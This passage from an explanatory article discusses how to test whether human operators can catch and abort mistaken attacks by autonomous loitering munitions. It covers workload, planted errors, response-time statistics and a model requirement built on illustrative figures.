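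Operators in the test should supervise as many munitions as they would in combat, at several levels of workload. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, had 28 students keep simulated aircraft apart. As the share of time they were busy rose from a third to 90%, their error rate rose steadily, from about 28% to 36% on the fitted line. The experiment found no threshold at 70%, the level below which the usual rule of thumb treats workload as safe. A project that tests only at a low workload could therefore underestimate errors at higher workloads, even below 70%. The longest breaks lasted 30 seconds, so this experiment can't replace a test with long waits.

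The machine has to make mistakes during the test so that testers can measure whether operators catch them. In the air-defence simulator, researchers can mark events in advance at which a computer-controlled teammate will make an error or fail to act. Testers of the munition could similarly make its software label a tractor as a tank. They should vary the tractor, the light and the distance, because operators who catch obvious errors may miss subtle ones. *Short Range Air Defense (SHORAD) Engagement Performance Criteria*, a US military study that derived standards from a simulator, planned further tests to calibrate those standards for scenario difficulty. Without such calibration, a project could pass by using only easy scenarios.

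The test needs to measure at least the share of wrong attacks that operators stop in time and the share of right attacks that they stop by mistake. Neither speed nor the number of errors caught is a good measure on its own. An operator who vetoes every attack catches all of the machine's mistakes but makes the weapon useless.

Realistic waiting makes such a test slow. To show with 95% confidence that operators stop at least 90% of wrong attacks, they must catch all 29 of 29 planted errors, or 45 of 46. If testers plant one error in each two-hour watch, 29 errors take 58 hours. They could plant more per watch, but operators would soon learn to expect them. Using many operators for one or two watches each is better. The calculation also assumes that each error is an independent trial, and 29 errors given to the same person mainly show how good that person is.

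### Why averages mislead

Response times usually have a long tail. Most people answer within a few seconds of each other, but some take two or three times as long, and nobody takes less than zero. A *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, often describes this well. The share of decisions made within *t* seconds is then

share = Φ(ln(*t* ÷ median) ÷ *s*)

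where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *s*, the standard deviation of the logarithms, measures the spread. Suppose that operators have a median of 6 seconds and a spread of 0.5. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented.

| Decision window | Decisions made in time |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 36% |
| 6.8 seconds (the average response time) | 60% |
| 10 seconds | 85% |
| 14 seconds | 95% |
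| 19 seconds | 99% |

If the project sets the window at the average decision time, operators decide too late in 40% of cases. With ARI's five seconds, they decide too late in 64%. The window must be about 14 seconds, more than twice the median, to include 95% of decisions.

A project that compares displays by their averages can also choose the wrong one. Suppose a second display gives a median of 7 seconds but a spread of only 0.2. Its average is 7.1 seconds, slightly slower than the first display's 6.8. But operators answer within 10 seconds in 96% of cases with the second display, compared with 85% with the first. When there is a deadline, speeding up the slowest answers helps more than speeding up the typical ones.

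Pooling easy and hard cases also hides how often operators run out of time on the hard ones. Suppose operators take a median of 6 seconds for tanks and 9 for tractors that look like tanks, with a spread of 0.5 for both, and one in ten selected vehicles is a tractor. With a 14-second window, operators answer in time for 94% of all vehicles but only 81% of the tractors, which are the reason for having an operator.

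### A completed requirement

The NATO group's model requirement on time leaves each project to replace "[sufficient time]" with its own value. Boardman and McNeish list separate requirements for understanding the system's state and for predicting its behaviour, each with its own brackets. For the munition over the road, a project could fill in the one on time as follows, again with invented values:

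> When a munition selects a vehicle, the system shall show trained operators a picture no more than 2 seconds old, then give them at least 14 seconds before the last moment when an abort would still work. With that time, operators must stop at least 90% of attacks on wrongly selected vehicles and at most 5% of attacks on correctly selected ones. In at least 95% of checks, they must also know which vehicle the munition has selected and what the munition will do if they do nothing. They must meet these thresholds in the second hour of a watch, with four munitions searching, both when one selects a vehicle and when two do so at once.

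The requirement is awkwardly worded, but it is specific enough for a weapon to fail. The 14 seconds start when the operator can see something. Testers score the one-vehicle and two-vehicle cases separately, because good results in the common, easy case would otherwise hide bad results in the rarer, hard one. The last part of the requirement covers cognitive alignment, which testers should check in separate runs because the questions they ask can change what operators look at.

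Somebody also has to justify the 90% figure, which means that one wrong attack in ten goes ahead. If 2 of every 100 vehicles the munition selects are wrong targets, about 2 in every 1,000 selections will end in a mistaken attack. Engineers can calculate this rate, but commanders and governments must decide whether it is acceptable near a given town.

With one vehicle at a time, the operators with the 6-second median would narrowly pass if they were no slower with tractors. About 95% of their answers come in time, and if 95% of those are right, they stop about 91% of wrong attacks. With two vehicles at once, an operator who handles them one after the other answers in time for the second in only about 60% of cases. If the tractor is equally likely to be either vehicle, operators stop about 74% of wrong attacks and clearly fail.

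### When the weapon fails

The project team can slow the weapon down. For 95% of answers about the later vehicle to arrive in time, operators need about 23 seconds after both pictures appear. If one munition circles for another ten seconds whenever two munitions find a match at the same time, its operator has 24 seconds, and the pair passes the test. The extra circling uses a little fuel, and sometimes the target is lost.

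The unit can also narrow the task. If only one munition searches at a time, two can never select vehicles at once, but the unit covers less road. Restricting the munitions to roads without farm traffic would instead avoid many of the tractors. This restriction wouldn't give the operator more time, but fewer attacks would depend on a late veto.

A better display might help, but for operators to judge both vehicles within 14 seconds in 95% of cases, the median time per vehicle would have to fall from 6 seconds to about 3.6. Showing the vehicles side by side and marking what is unusual about each might save a second or two, so the project would probably need a slower munition as well. It would also have to repeat the planted-error test with the new display, because operators who answer faster may be agreeing with the machine more readily.

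If none of this works, people can decide before the munition takes off, with limits on its targets and area and an expiry time. Testers would then have to check instead how often the commander's judgement at launch still holds when the munition strikes. Near a town, that judgement may go out of date within minutes. If the weapon fails this test as well, the army should not use it there.

Lowering the 90% to whatever the weapon achieved is sometimes defensible, for example for a weapon that will fly only over open sea, but officials should give the reason in writing and restrict the weapon to those conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants every military AI system to have, before the government buys it, a "model card" listing its known failures and the uses for which it is not certified. For this munition, the card could state that one operator may supervise only one searching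 munition unless the software delays the second attack.

A passing result also doesn't stay valid indefinitely. Boardman and McNeish recommend reassessing human control when developers retrain the software, when the weapon becomes part of a larger system and when its surroundings change radically, though they expect this to be hard to do quickly during an operation. Operators who recognised tractors reliably in summer may need several seconds longer when snow covers the wheels.
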